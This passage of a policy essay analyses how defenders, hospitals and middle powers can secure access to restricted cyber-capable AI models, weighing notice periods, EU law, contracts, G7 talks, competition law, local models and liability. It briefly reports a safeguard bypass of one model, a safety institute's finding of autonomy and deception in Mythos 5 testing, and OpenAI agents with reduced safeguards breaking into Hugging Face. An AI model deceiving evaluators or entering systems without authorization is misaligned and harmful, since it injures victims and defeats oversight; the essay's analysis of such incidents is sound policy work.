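An invented example shows what these periods are worth. A defender has used a restricted model to find and confirm 400 flaws, and fixes 40 a week with the model's help in writing and testing patches. The queue takes ten weeks, or 70 days, to clear. If the developer withdraws the model:

**Flaws left = 400 − 40 × (days of notice ÷ 7), and never less than zero**

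With no notice, all 400 remain. Thirty days leave about 229, and 76 days leave none, with six days to spare.

The defender can presumably still fix flaws without the model, only more slowly. The last column supposes that it manages 20 a week.

| Notice | Comparable case | Flaws left when access ends | Day on which it fixes the last flaw |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | The June directive | 400 | 140 |
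| 30 days | Anthropic's termination clause | 229 | 110 |
| 60 days | Anthropic's minimum for retiring a public model | 57 | 80 |
| 76 days | OpenAI's notice to Cursor | 0 | 70 |

Each extra day of notice, up to the 70th, lets this defender finish its repairs one day earlier. Notice beyond that doesn't help it. A hospital with the same 400 flaws and two IT staff who together fix ten a week would need 280 days, far longer than any period in the table.

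Notice of the end date also helps because the defender's team can stop searching and put everyone on repairs, starting with the worst flaws. If the team keeps scanning and confirms ten new flaws a week, the queue shrinks by only 30 a week, and about 74 flaws remain after 76 days.

The length of a suspension understates how hard it is to manage when nobody knows in advance how long it will last. In June, nobody could tell customers whether the models would return in three days or never. A team that expected a short break would wait, while one that expected a permanent loss would start moving to another model. Because the suspension lasted 19 days, the second team might have just finished moving when access came back.

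### Notice and exit rules in EU law

Financial regulators in Europe have a similar worry, that a bank will come to depend on a technology supplier and then lose it, and EU law already addresses this. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Their contracts with technology suppliers must state the minimum notice for ending the service. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also provide an adequate transition period, during which the supplier keeps the service running while the firm switches to another supplier or takes the work in-house. The firm must prepare and test an exit plan.

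DORA doesn't specify how many days an adequate period must last. For the defender in the example, it would be about 70 days, more than twice what Anthropic's general terms provide. But a bank would first have to show that searching its code for flaws supports a critical or important function. It could argue that an attack through an unrepaired flaw might stop payments. A supplier could reply that stopping the scans would not immediately interrupt payments.

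The EU Data Act's rules on switching between cloud services, which took effect in September 2025, set time limits. A provider can't demand more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible, and it must keep the service running meanwhile. The customer gets at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. Two months' notice plus 30 days for the move is about 90 days, enough to clear the queue of 400.

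Those periods protect customers from lock-in and start when the customer decides to leave, so they did not help the June customers, who had lost access involuntarily. The Act's help with moving data is also of limited use. A customer can take its list of flaws and unfinished patches with it, but not Mythos 5, and using a rival's restricted model requires a new approval that no switching rule guarantees.

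Neither law could have kept the models available in June, because a US company that receives an immediate order from its own government will obey it and deal with European contract claims afterward. DORA's exit plan would still have helped, because a bank that had already tested a second model could have switched that weekend. DORA doesn't cover hospitals, and few of them will have written such a plan voluntarily.

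### When to withdraw access immediately

A developer makes a bad promise if it says it will never cut anyone off without warning, because sometimes access has to end immediately. Suppose a thief uses a stolen account to break into one organization a day. Thirty days' notice would let him break into 30 organizations, whereas closing the account at once would harm no honest users.

That argument supports closing the thief's account but isn't enough to justify closing everybody's. Closing every account would be justified if many people had a universal jailbreak (a technique that unlocks a whole class of dangerous abilities) and the developer couldn't tell who was using it. Anthropic concedes that somebody will probably find one eventually, and it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to detect and stop such attacks.

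The best defense of the directive is that officials rarely know at the start which kind of problem they have. On June 12, the Commerce Department had a report of a way around the safeguards in Fable 5, a three-day-old model available to hundreds of millions of people, and waiting for certainty could have been a serious mistake. This defense is much weaker for Mythos 5, whose approved users already had a version without those safeguards. The bypass gave them nothing new, so it was a poor reason to withdraw their access.

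With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for judging how bad a jailbreak is. It has four criteria:

- how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people can find it

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on effort, since Anthropic says it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. A scale like this would give officials a reason to act within hours in some cases and within weeks in others. But the companies drafting it sell the models that would be shut down after a high score, so the government would need to do its own scoring.

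Developers can also make a fast withdrawal less disruptive by shutting down access in stages. They would first block exploit writing and new searches, but keep patch writing and testing available for a fixed time. Anthropic's division between Defense Access and Red Team Access already separates some of these uses. If the developer in the example cuts off everything for two days while it investigates and then restores access for repairs only, the defender clears its queue on day 71 instead of day 140.

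Repair access can be misused. To test a patch, an engineer often has to run the attack it is meant to stop, so a thief who kept repair access would still be able to run some attacks. The developer could limit this access to flaws that the user had registered before the shutdown, and to users it had verified again since. It could also leave an older model running, as Anthropic did in June. Users lose little under this arrangement when the older model is almost as good.

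The nationality problem needs a different kind of preparation, which is agreeing in advance on who keeps access. Within two weeks of the directive, the government and Anthropic had agreed on a list of organizations that could safely have Mythos 5 back. If they had drawn up that list before June 12, the hospitals and power companies on it might never have lost the model. Drawing it up earlier would also have forced both sides to decide what they were worried about.

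## Ways to guarantee access

Guaranteed access is a commitment, enforceable to some degree, that a party will obtain a capability on stated terms. One form would be an advance agreement on who keeps access to a model in an emergency. The terms can cover several things, most of which are of little use alone.

A right to use Mythos doesn't help the hospital if the service is full whenever its engineers log in. The developer could reserve computing for it, say a billion tokens a month, but the hospital would still need a price it could afford. A fixed price doesn't help if the developer has sold all its capacity. The developer could also guarantee a place in the queue, for example by promising hospitals each new model within 30 days of the first partners. Because that promise covers future models, it doesn't lose value with each new release as a promise of Mythos 5.2 would.

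A developer or security firm could also promise the hospital only the model's results. The hospital would get findings about its own software and patches for the products it buys, without using the model itself.

An export order like the June 2026 directive is the hardest test for any of these promises, because a company can't lawfully supply what its government forbids. Published patches would be least affected, because US export rules generally exempt software that anyone can download. Fixes already released would stay available after an order against a model, though the order could stop the search for more.

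### Long-term contracts

A long-term contract obliges the developer to provide access, and the customer can enforce that obligation in court or arbitration. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a paper on countries that depend on foreign AI, advises customers to ask for notice and a transition period where they can get them. When the June order to Anthropic cut off access to its models, businesses and governments in allied countries had no contractual remedy. Customers who used the models through a cloud platform also lost access, because the platforms had no other source.

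A contract can make the developer pay for an interruption, even though it can't override an export order. Suppose Anthropic had agreed to pay the hospital $10,000 for each day without access, whatever the cause. The hospital would have received $190,000 for the 19 days in June, which it could have spent on engineers. That is more than the $134,200 it cost to search and repair the appointment system in the earlier example. But if a thousand hospitals had the same clause, Anthropic would have owed them $190 million for a shutdown it didn't choose. A developer would refuse such terms or raise its prices to cover the risk, so banks and governments are far more likely to get them than hospitals.

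Another weakness of reserved computing is that the Defense Production Act lets the US government put its own orders first when national defense requires it. A customer with reserved capacity in an American data center could lose its place during a wave of attacks, when it needed the capacity most.

### The G7's trusted partners

Governments might obtain promises of access that their hospitals couldn't get on their own. Three days after the June directive, G7 leaders met in Evian, France, and their representatives discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Diplomats quoted in The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* said the talks were mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had issued the directive. The partners could be countries or companies. If France were a partner, a French hospital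 might qualify through its government, but if the partners were companies, the hospital would have to be accepted as a partner itself.

The G7 summit ended without a scheme for access to frontier AI. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that the joint statement pledged closer coordination and asked officials to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. President Emmanuel Macron expected progress on access within weeks and argued that nobody would buy American AI that could be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

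The United States restored access within weeks. But when the controls ended on June 30, the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports. EU officials were still working out the scope of a technology dialogue with Washington, including how often to meet. An official from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) wanted trusted partners to help design the controls rather than have them imposed.

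In late September, the White House asked American developers to stop giving Britain's AISI early access to new models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which relays reports by The Telegraph and Politico. The administration argued that the developers were American and that the first safety checks should take place in the United States. The companies didn't object, and Anthropic limited AISI's access to Mythos 5.1. The administration had reversed its position by October 12. Although this episode concerned testing rather than defense, an informal request was enough to interrupt access for a close ally's own evaluators, and a British hospital could hardly expect better treatment.

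On November 15 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners, which Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) lists as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the UK. The signatories agreed to protect the supply chains behind advanced AI and to set up working groups, including one on adoption. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* adds that they must strengthen safeguards against theft and illicit transfer of sensitive AI technology. Neither report mentions a duty to supply models in return.

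The Commerce Department released new chip rules the same day. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that exporting advanced chips to Singapore or the UAE now requires a license, with exceptions for certain US-related parties in Singapore and pre-approved entities in the UAE. Chip designers headquartered in Israel can't qualify for "authorized" status and face immediate disruption unless they already have a separate approval. Three of the nine partners therefore faced new restrictions in the week they signed.

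The G7 idea has so far produced no enforceable guarantee. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* sees it as a system of conditional access, in which Washington sorts its allies into tiers. The Strategist's *After Mythos, Australia should prepare to battle for access to frontier AI* compares decisions about sharing AI to fighter aircraft exports, since the United States sells Australia the F-35 but withheld the F-22. It adds that a government might prefer to keep a hacking model to itself because sharing it helps rivals repair the flaws that the government's own intelligence services exploit.

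A stronger agreement would commit the United States to published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, remedies, and exemptions for allies. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend seeking all four, but they doubt that any assurance would be fully believed. They cite the precedent of satellite navigation, where Washington degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, so Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

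### Import deals with several suppliers

In *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht proposes that middle powers (countries with money and skills but no frontier developer) buy AI under national framework agreements. A government would negotiate with several developers for its own use and would also set guarantees and conditions for those developers' contracts with the country's private companies. A hospital, for example, could then rely on terms it would not have won alone.

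Leicht separates three risks because each needs a different remedy. First, a supplier may keep raising its price or offer a weaker version of the model. Customers can switch suppliers if they build software that works with any model. Second, a supplier may divert scarce computing to its own country or to training. AI output can't be stockpiled like oil, so a country that relies on foreign suppliers needs data centers in several places, including some at home. The third and worst risk is a complete cutoff. Leicht recommends preparing for it with secure domestic infrastructure for national security work and a fallback developer that allies jointly sustain, such as France's Mistral, even if its models are somewhat weaker.

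Having several suppliers helps less when one government can stop them all. If each of three American suppliers has a 10% chance of failing this year, for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. Adding a 5% chance that Washington orders all three to stop raises the chance of losing every supplier to about 5.1%, and a fourth American supplier would barely reduce it. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, plus an open-weight model. In practice, this means one American and one Chinese supplier, which many governments wouldn't accept for security work.

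But the June directive covered only one company, and in that case a second American supplier did help. A European Commission spokesman told Axios that the EU had GPT-5.5-Cyber while it negotiated for Mythos.

*Cut Off*, a later essay by Leicht, suggests a way to make suppliers keep their word. A country would offer cheap energy for American data centers on its territory in exchange for a contractual right to frontier models. If the developer broke the contract, the country could cut the power. This threat is serious because a one-gigawatt data center costs almost $40 billion, by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures.

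The threat works best against a developer that breaks its promise by choice. If an export order forced the cutoff, the country would be punishing a company for obeying the law, and would also lose the data center's services. Leicht answers that the technology companies would lobby Washington against any such order to protect their investments. Lobbying might shorten a cutoff, but it would give the hospital nothing to enforce. The data centers would also take years to build.

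### A duty to supply under competition law

Competition law sometimes forces a dominant company to share an essential facility, which is something its rivals can't do without. A court or regulator enforces the duty, whether or not the company agrees.

The EU's main test comes from *Bronner*, a 1998 case about an Austrian newspaper that wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice required the newspaper to show three things:

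- the refusal would be likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking
- the refusal had no objective justification
- the service was indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute

The newspaper lost because it could still sell through the post, shops and kiosks, even if these worked less well.

A hospital would fail the first condition because it doesn't compete with Anthropic. A security firm with a code scanner that competes with Claude Security would have a better case, but it would still have to prove that Anthropic is dominant and that nothing could replace Mythos. That is difficult because OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber and anyone can download GLM-5.3.

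The Court relaxed the test in 2025, in a case about Google's refusal to let an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto. If a dominant company builds a digital platform for other companies to use, an applicant no longer has to prove that the platform is indispensable. The company can still refuse if access would compromise the platform's security, an argument the developer of a hacking model could obviously make. The app's owner first asked Google for access in September 2018, more than six years before the ruling, while the head start for Glasswing's first partners lasted about four months.

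US law is less favorable to applicants. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), a federal appeals court required proof that a monopolist controls an essential facility, that a competitor can't reasonably duplicate it, that the monopolist has denied access, and that sharing is feasible. The Supreme Court said in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that it had never recognized the essential facilities doctrine. It has been more willing to help a company that a monopolist used to deal with. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), it upheld a verdict against a ski operator that had no good business reason for ending a joint ticket with a smaller rival. A company that has lost access might therefore have a slightly better case than one that never had it. In either system, an export order would almost certainly justify the refusal.

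### Universal service

Universal service rules suit the hospital better because they protect customers rather than competitors. EU countries must ensure that consumers can get adequate, affordable broadband, and may cover a provider's losses with public money or an industry levy. In the United States, telecommunications companies pay into a fund that covers 65% of the cost of broadband for eligible rural health providers.

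An equivalent law for AI could require developers to serve any hospital or utility that met published security conditions. Developers would pay a share of their revenue into a fund. A regulator would handle complaints, so hospitals and utilities wouldn't have to sue. If developers' annual revenue totaled $100 billion, for example, a 1% levy would raise $1 billion every year, an amount OpenAI has offered once.

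What the subsidy covers matters as much as its size. If the fund paid 65% of the token bill in the earlier example, the hospital would still owe $106,250 of the $134,200 total. If it also paid 65% of the cost of checking, repairs and meeting the access rules, the hospital would owe $46,970.

Such a law would take years to pass and would help only people in the country that passed it. A careless user of Mythos could also let an attacker in, whereas a telephone subscriber can't do much damage to the network. A universal right is therefore easier to defend for a scanning service or an older model than for the newest restricted model.

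### The influenza precedent

The World Health Organization (WHO) already runs a scheme in which manufacturers promise part of their future output to countries that couldn't compete for it. The scheme grew out of a dispute in 2007, when Indonesia withheld bird flu samples from WHO, objecting that foreign companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. WHO's members settled the dispute in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries share viruses in return for access to vaccines and other benefits.

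National laboratories send viruses with pandemic potential to a WHO network, which studies them and prepares material for vaccine production. A vaccine or antiviral manufacturer that wants this material signs a contract with WHO and chooses at least two of six commitments:

- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line
- reserve at least 10% of that vaccine for WHO at affordable prices
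- donate an agreed number of antiviral treatments
- reserve an agreed number of antiviral treatments at affordable prices
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms
- license its technology royalty-free

WHO can negotiate the vaccine percentages between 5% and 20%. GSK, for example, agreed in 2012 to donate 7.5% of its output and reserve another 2.5% at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also pay WHO a combined $28 million a year, about half of what the network cost to run when the framework began.

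The promise applies to vaccine as the manufacturer produces it, so WHO doesn't have to wait for earlier orders to be filled. Suppose a factory makes 20 million doses a month and rich countries have ordered the first 100 million. Without the framework, WHO would wait five months for its first dose. With a 10% share, it would get two million doses in the first month.

The manufacturer owes the duty to WHO, which can take an unresolved dispute to binding arbitration. Nobody has tested this in a pandemic, because the last influenza pandemic was in 2009. A government could still stop the exports, as similar cases show. In 2009 Australia had its vaccine manufacturer CSL meet domestic needs before supplying the United States, and in 2021 India held back COVID-19 vaccine meant for poorer countries. WHO members nonetheless agreed in 2025 to aim for a higher share in future pandemics. Their Pandemic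 Agreement sets a target of 20% of production, at least half of it donated, but countries still had to negotiate an annex before the agreement could take effect.

The first problem with the comparison to AI is bargaining power. Vaccine manufacturers sign because they want the viruses. Outsiders have no similar material to withhold from AI developers, who already have the world's public code. Middle powers can offer energy, data center sites and, in a few cases, chipmaking equipment, but a hospital can't offer any of these.

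A hospital can still use a vaccine dose if the manufacturer stops cooperating, but it loses access to a hosted model when the developer withdraws it. An attacker who steals the hospital's login can use the model against other people, whereas nobody can use a vaccine dose to start a pandemic. Hospitals have nurses who know how to give injections, but many have nobody who can repair software.

A promise to deliver findings would avoid some of these problems. Developers could commit 10% of their scanning capacity to a public body, which would choose the systems to search and send the results to the people who run them. A tenth of Glasswing's $100 million in credits, or $10 million, would cover about 23 million lines of code at the cost per line of OpenAI's Linux search. That is around 230 systems the size of the hospital's. The hospitals would still need money for repairs, and developers would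 need a reason to sign. A government could make the commitment a condition of buying from them.

### Models that no supplier can switch off

A country can also prepare for a guarantee to fail by keeping a model it can run itself. If a developer licensed a closed model for storage in a national data center, the country could keep using it after an order stopped new deliveries. The order might still cut off updates and make continued use a breach of the license.

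The November chip rules removed one obstacle to such an arrangement by deleting a control on exporting the parameters of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight. The control was part of a Biden-era rule that the government had already said it wouldn't enforce. But the Commerce Department can still impose restrictions by letter, as it did with one company in June. Developers also have reason to refuse, since many countries, Leicht warns, haven't begun to think about securing their data centers against theft.

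Users don't need the developer's permission to run an open-weight model once they have downloaded it, but running one takes far more hardware than storing it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fit on a single large hard drive, but its developer recommends at least 64 specialized chips to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country would need to spend tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars on computing that could run such models for government and critical infrastructure, plus tens of millions more each year to test the models and train staff. They advise keeping a copy of the parameters within the country, since a government can close a download site as easily as a developer can close a service.

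The supply of future open models is also uncertain. The United States might restrict Chinese ones, according to reports in July. Microsoft, NVIDIA, Mozilla and others published a statement supporting open models as tools for defenders, while two leading developers of closed models lobbied the other way. China could also stop its companies from releasing their best models. A stored copy would still work after either decision, but it would gradually fall behind newer models.

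Whether a weaker fallback model is good enough depends on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski think one is enough for sorting alerts, reviewing code and deciding which patches come first. It may be inadequate for finding the flaws that the best attackers find. In the test on 41 past Chrome flaws, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. The later GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos Preview, so a fallback can improve quickly as long as someone keeps releasing new models.

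A country that rents its computing abroad has less control than one that owns it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop others from using data centers in third countries to get around chip restrictions. The Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule targets companies based in China and other restricted countries, so it doesn't stop a French hospital from renting chips in Norway. But it extends American control to data centers abroad through the chips inside them.

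### A model built by middle powers

Middle powers could also build a frontier model together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership like the particle physics laboratory CERN or the aircraft maker Airbus. Members would pool money, chips, researchers and data, and would have guaranteed access to the resulting model. An institution they governed themselves would be responsible for providing that access.

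The blueprint compares this plan with importing closed models, adopting open ones and supporting national companies. Its objection to imports is that a supplier can restrict them. Open models lag behind, and national companies duplicate one another's spending. Because training is a fixed cost that doesn't depend on the number of users, sharing it makes sense. The projections are:

| Year | Leading training run | Leading computing cluster |
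|---|---:|---:|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

These figures are extrapolated from past growth and may be too low. The blueprint notes that Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. A serious developer also has to pay for several runs and many failed experiments.

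In October 2025 the United States had nearly 14 times as much AI computing as the other six G7 countries combined, according to the blueprint. The EU plans up to five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each. All five together would have slightly fewer chips than the 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski attribute to a single American site, Colossus 2.

In their blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic about talent, since 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people born elsewhere who now work for American developers, and the partnership would have to persuade them to leave. Abecassis and colleagues hope to attract them with good salaries and a commitment to responsible development.

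Leicht thinks that middle powers are very unlikely to catch up and that trying could be worse than doing nothing. A government that has spent heavily on its own model may keep waiting for it to succeed and miss the chance to negotiate good terms for importing AI. The blueprint concedes that the partnership would still need chips sold by American companies, so Washington could slow the project, though it couldn't switch off a finished model. A joint model would arrive too late to protect against attackers in the next year or two. It is a more reasonable investment for countries that expect to depend on AI for decades.

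### Whether access is enough

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue in *Access is Not Safety* that guaranteed access would not remove the most important dependence. A country with a perfect contract for Mythos would still have no say in how Anthropic trained it, what behavior the training rewarded or how fast the company moved on to a more powerful model. They point out that Mythos 5, the model Europe wanted, showed alarming behavior during cyber testing in July. AISI said it had never seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

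Both contributed to the Oxford blueprint and use this argument to support its partnership. They are right that access and control are separate. But they accept that a partnership wouldn't automatically make safer choices, and its model might behave just as badly. The hospital also doesn't need to influence Anthropic's training methods to benefit from a patch. Control matters more to a government that plans to run its tax office or armed forces on the model.

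The opposite objection is that guarantees make everyone less safe by giving more people access. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* would limit the most dangerous capabilities to selected defenders. A guarantee makes that harder because the developer has to admit people it would otherwise refuse and is less free to remove them. If someone breaks into a hospital with guaranteed access, the contract could protect the intruder's access too, unless it allows immediate suspension.

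The objection applies most strongly to storing closed models abroad. Suppose 20 countries each hold a copy, and each copy has a 1% chance of being stolen this year. The chance that at least one is stolen is about 18%, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. A hosted service carries less risk because the developer can still close accounts. Guaranteeing findings and patches adds no users, though somebody still has to protect the findings until the patches are ready. The objection doesn't apply to open-weight models, because attackers can download them too.

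### Comparing the guarantees

The scores below are judgments based on the evidence above. Speed means how soon an outsider could benefit, and leak risk means the added chance that attackers obtain the model.

| Arrangement | Enforceability | Speed | Cost | Leak risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term contract | Medium: customers can sue, but an export order excuses the developer | Fast: weeks or months | Medium: buyers pay extra for reserved capacity and compensation | Medium: more users, whom the developer can monitor |
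| G7 trusted partner status | Low: no published terms and no court | Slow: no scheme almost six months after the summit | Low in money, though Washington may want concessions | Medium: more users, with vetting |
| Import deals with several suppliers | Medium: host countries have some leverage, but one order could stop every American supplier | Medium: months for contracts, years for data centers | High: subsidized energy and duplicate suppliers | Medium: more companies and sites to protect |
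| Duty under competition law | Low: hospitals don't qualify, and security can justify refusal | Slow: cases take years | High for the company that sues | Low: courts are unlikely to order risky access |
| Universal service law | High at home, where a regulator enforces it; none abroad | Slow: needs legislation | Medium: a levy or public money | Medium for a restricted model, low for a scanning service |
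| Influenza-style share, delivered as findings | Medium: contracts bind, but developers need a reason to sign | Slow to negotiate, quick once in force | Medium: developers give up capacity, and recipients still pay for repairs | Low: recipients never use the model |
| Closed model held locally | High after delivery, since the holder has a copy | Slow: needs the developer's consent and a secure site | High: computing, licenses and strong security | High: one theft is permanent |
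| Open-weight model held locally | High: nobody can take the copy back | Fast where the computing exists | Medium to high: up to hundreds of millions of dollars for a country | None added: anyone can already download it |
| Model built by middle powers | High for members, if the founding agreement gives them rights; none for others | Very slow: years | Very high: billions of dollars, repeatedly | Medium to high: many countries and staff handle one model |

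## What fairness requires of a restricted release

A guarantee can secure access for a hospital, but it doesn't show that the hospital deserved a place more than somebody else. It also doesn't help people who never applied but are harmed. Arguments about fairness in these programs tend to mix three questions: whether developers may expose outsiders to the risk at all, whether the right organizations get access, and whether the selection process is acceptable. Anthropic could choose Glasswing's members by a flawless public procedure and still expose a hospital to a new danger while giving it nothing in return.

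### Imposing the risk

Standard risk analysis multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity, adds up the results and accepts the risk if the total benefits are larger. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Sven Ove Hansson (2004) objects that this ignores who bears the harm. He imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can either send in the only competent repairman, who will fix the leak but has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion, or let the gas out, which gives each of 10,000 neighbors a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if he doesn't, so standard analysis favors sending him in. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him.

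Hansson starts from the presumption that nobody may expose others to risk, and looks for the conditions that override it. A greater benefit to somebody else isn't enough, because then one person could suffer for another's gain. A risk would be acceptable if it brought the exposed person a greater benefit, but requiring that in every case would mean banning driving, since a stranger's car endangers me without benefiting me. Driving becomes acceptable once we count the whole arrangement, in which I put up with your car and you put up with mine. People can also trade different risks, as when I live near a factory whose product you use and you live near one whose product I use.

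This suggests that a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Hansson adds that the system must be equitable, so that each exposed person gets a fair share of the benefits. Without this requirement, a system could be acceptable even if one class of people did all the dangerous jobs and was only slightly better off than it would be outside society, which seems unjust.

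Hansson's criterion gives a different answer from the standard method in the earlier calculation of exposure. In that example, a tighter restriction shortened exposure by two months for each slow-patching customer and lengthened it by three months for each outsider with custom software. This is acceptable under the standard method if there are enough slow-patching customers. Under Hansson's criterion, someone must also show each outsider that the arrangement benefits them. The simplest way would be paying for the outsider's repairs, so that the restriction no longer delays them.

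Whether the arrangement is good for an outsider depends on what we compare it with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital's yearly chance of a serious attack would be 5% if nobody had built models like Mythos, 12% if the developer had released one to everybody, and 8% under restricted release. Developers naturally compare 8% with 12%. Hansson's example of the two classes compares life inside the system with life outside it, which suggests 5% as the baseline. A developer can answer that its rivals would have built such a model anyway. That is a reasonable defense of one company but not of the industry, and Hansson's criterion applies to the whole system.

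Suppose somebody then repairs the hospital's own software and its risk falls to 4%. The hospital is now better off than if the models didn't exist. But if a Glasswing partner's risk has fallen from 5% to 1%, the partner's risk has dropped by four percentage points and the hospital's by only one. Hansson calls his rule preliminary and doesn't say how large a fair share is. The rule clearly rules out leaving the hospital at 8% with no compensating benefit, but it is much less useful for deciding between 4% and 3%.

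A fair release would have to give outsiders different things depending on why they are exposed. A company that runs only standard software mostly needs patches before attackers can exploit the flaws. An operator whose equipment has no patch needs a warning that explains what to disconnect. A hospital that built its own appointment system needs affordable help to find and fix the system's flaws. A patient whose records have already been stolen can only be compensated.

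Victims may also need the model itself in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they were running with reduced safety restrictions. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that commercial AI tools refused to help the company analyze the attack because they couldn't distinguish an investigation from an attack. Hugging Face instead used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyze more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. Safeguards meant to protect outsiders therefore hindered the victim and not the attacker. Developers could fix this fairly easily by approving likely victims in advance for access only while they are under attack.

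### Liability and compensation

An outsider's chance of compensation depends on who caused the harm. If an access holder attacks somebody's system without permission, the victim can sue the access holder. If an intruder uses a stolen account, the intruder is liable but usually hard to sue, and to get compensation from the developer or one of its vendors, the victim would have to prove that the company was careless. If the attacker used an open-weight model, the developer of the restricted model played no part in the harm. If a hospital suffers because nobody gave it access, it probably can't sue anyone, since American law rarely requires a company to help strangers.

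The victim's position is strongest when the developer's own agent broke in, as in the Hugging Face attack. On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over that attack. LASST wasn't a victim, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*, which relays a report by Politico. The group wants the court to forbid OpenAI from letting its technology enter other people's systems without authorization. "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," the group argued, as quoted by Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

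Much will depend on what OpenAI knew. LASST relies on a California law against knowingly accessing computers without permission, but OpenAI didn't work out that its own agents were probably responsible until a week after the attack ended. LASST argues that OpenAI already knew that hundreds of agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards (Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). Another California law, in force since January 2026, should help plaintiffs in cases like this. It bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though plaintiffs still have to prove the rest of their case.

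Hugging Face wouldn't get damages if LASST won, because LASST sued under the unfair competition law, which doesn't provide for them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources to sue. Instead, he asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents did and $100 million worth of computing power, so that developers and researchers could build new defenses. That would spread the compensation to other outsiders, unlike a payment to Hugging Face. But OpenAI hadn't publicly agreed to the request when Jacobs wrote. A small clinic would have less money to sue than Hugging Face, and any request it made would get far less publicity.

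Access holders have a contract with the developer, but it may give them little protection. Contracts for business software commonly cap the supplier's liability at what the customer paid in the previous year. Suppose a hospital under such a contract spent $43,000 on tokens to search its appointment system, and a fault by the developer caused $2 million of damage. The hospital could recover at most $43,000. If the tokens came from free credits, the cap could be zero. The organizations that subsidies are meant to help would then have the least protection, unless their contracts set a minimum cap.

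A contract's liability cap doesn't bind outsiders, but American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses from people who had no contract with the defendant. A patient physically injured in an attack would therefore have a better case than a company that lost a week's sales.

Proving the cause may be harder still. Hansson describes a chemical that raises the number of leukemia cases among 1,000 exposed people from 10 to 15. Statistics can show that it caused five of the cases, but nobody can tell which five. Similarly, if thieves got into a restricted model and break-ins at 1,000 hospitals rose from 10 a year to 15, the chance that the model caused any particular break-in would be one in three. Civil courts usually require the plaintiff's account to be more likely than not, so all 15 hospitals could lose their cases even though the model caused five of the break-ins.

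A compensation fund could avoid this. If each break-in costs $3 million, the five that the model caused did $15 million of harm. A fund could cover that total by paying each of the 15 victims $1 million, and nobody would have to identify the five. The United States already uses a tax on each vaccine dose to compensate people for some vaccine injuries, without requiring them to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. Developers could pay for an AI fund in a similar way, with higher rates for those whose models or agents had caused more harm, so that they still had a reason to be careful. The fund would need good figures, however. If break-ins rose from 100 to 105, nobody could distinguish the increase from chance.

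### Sharing access

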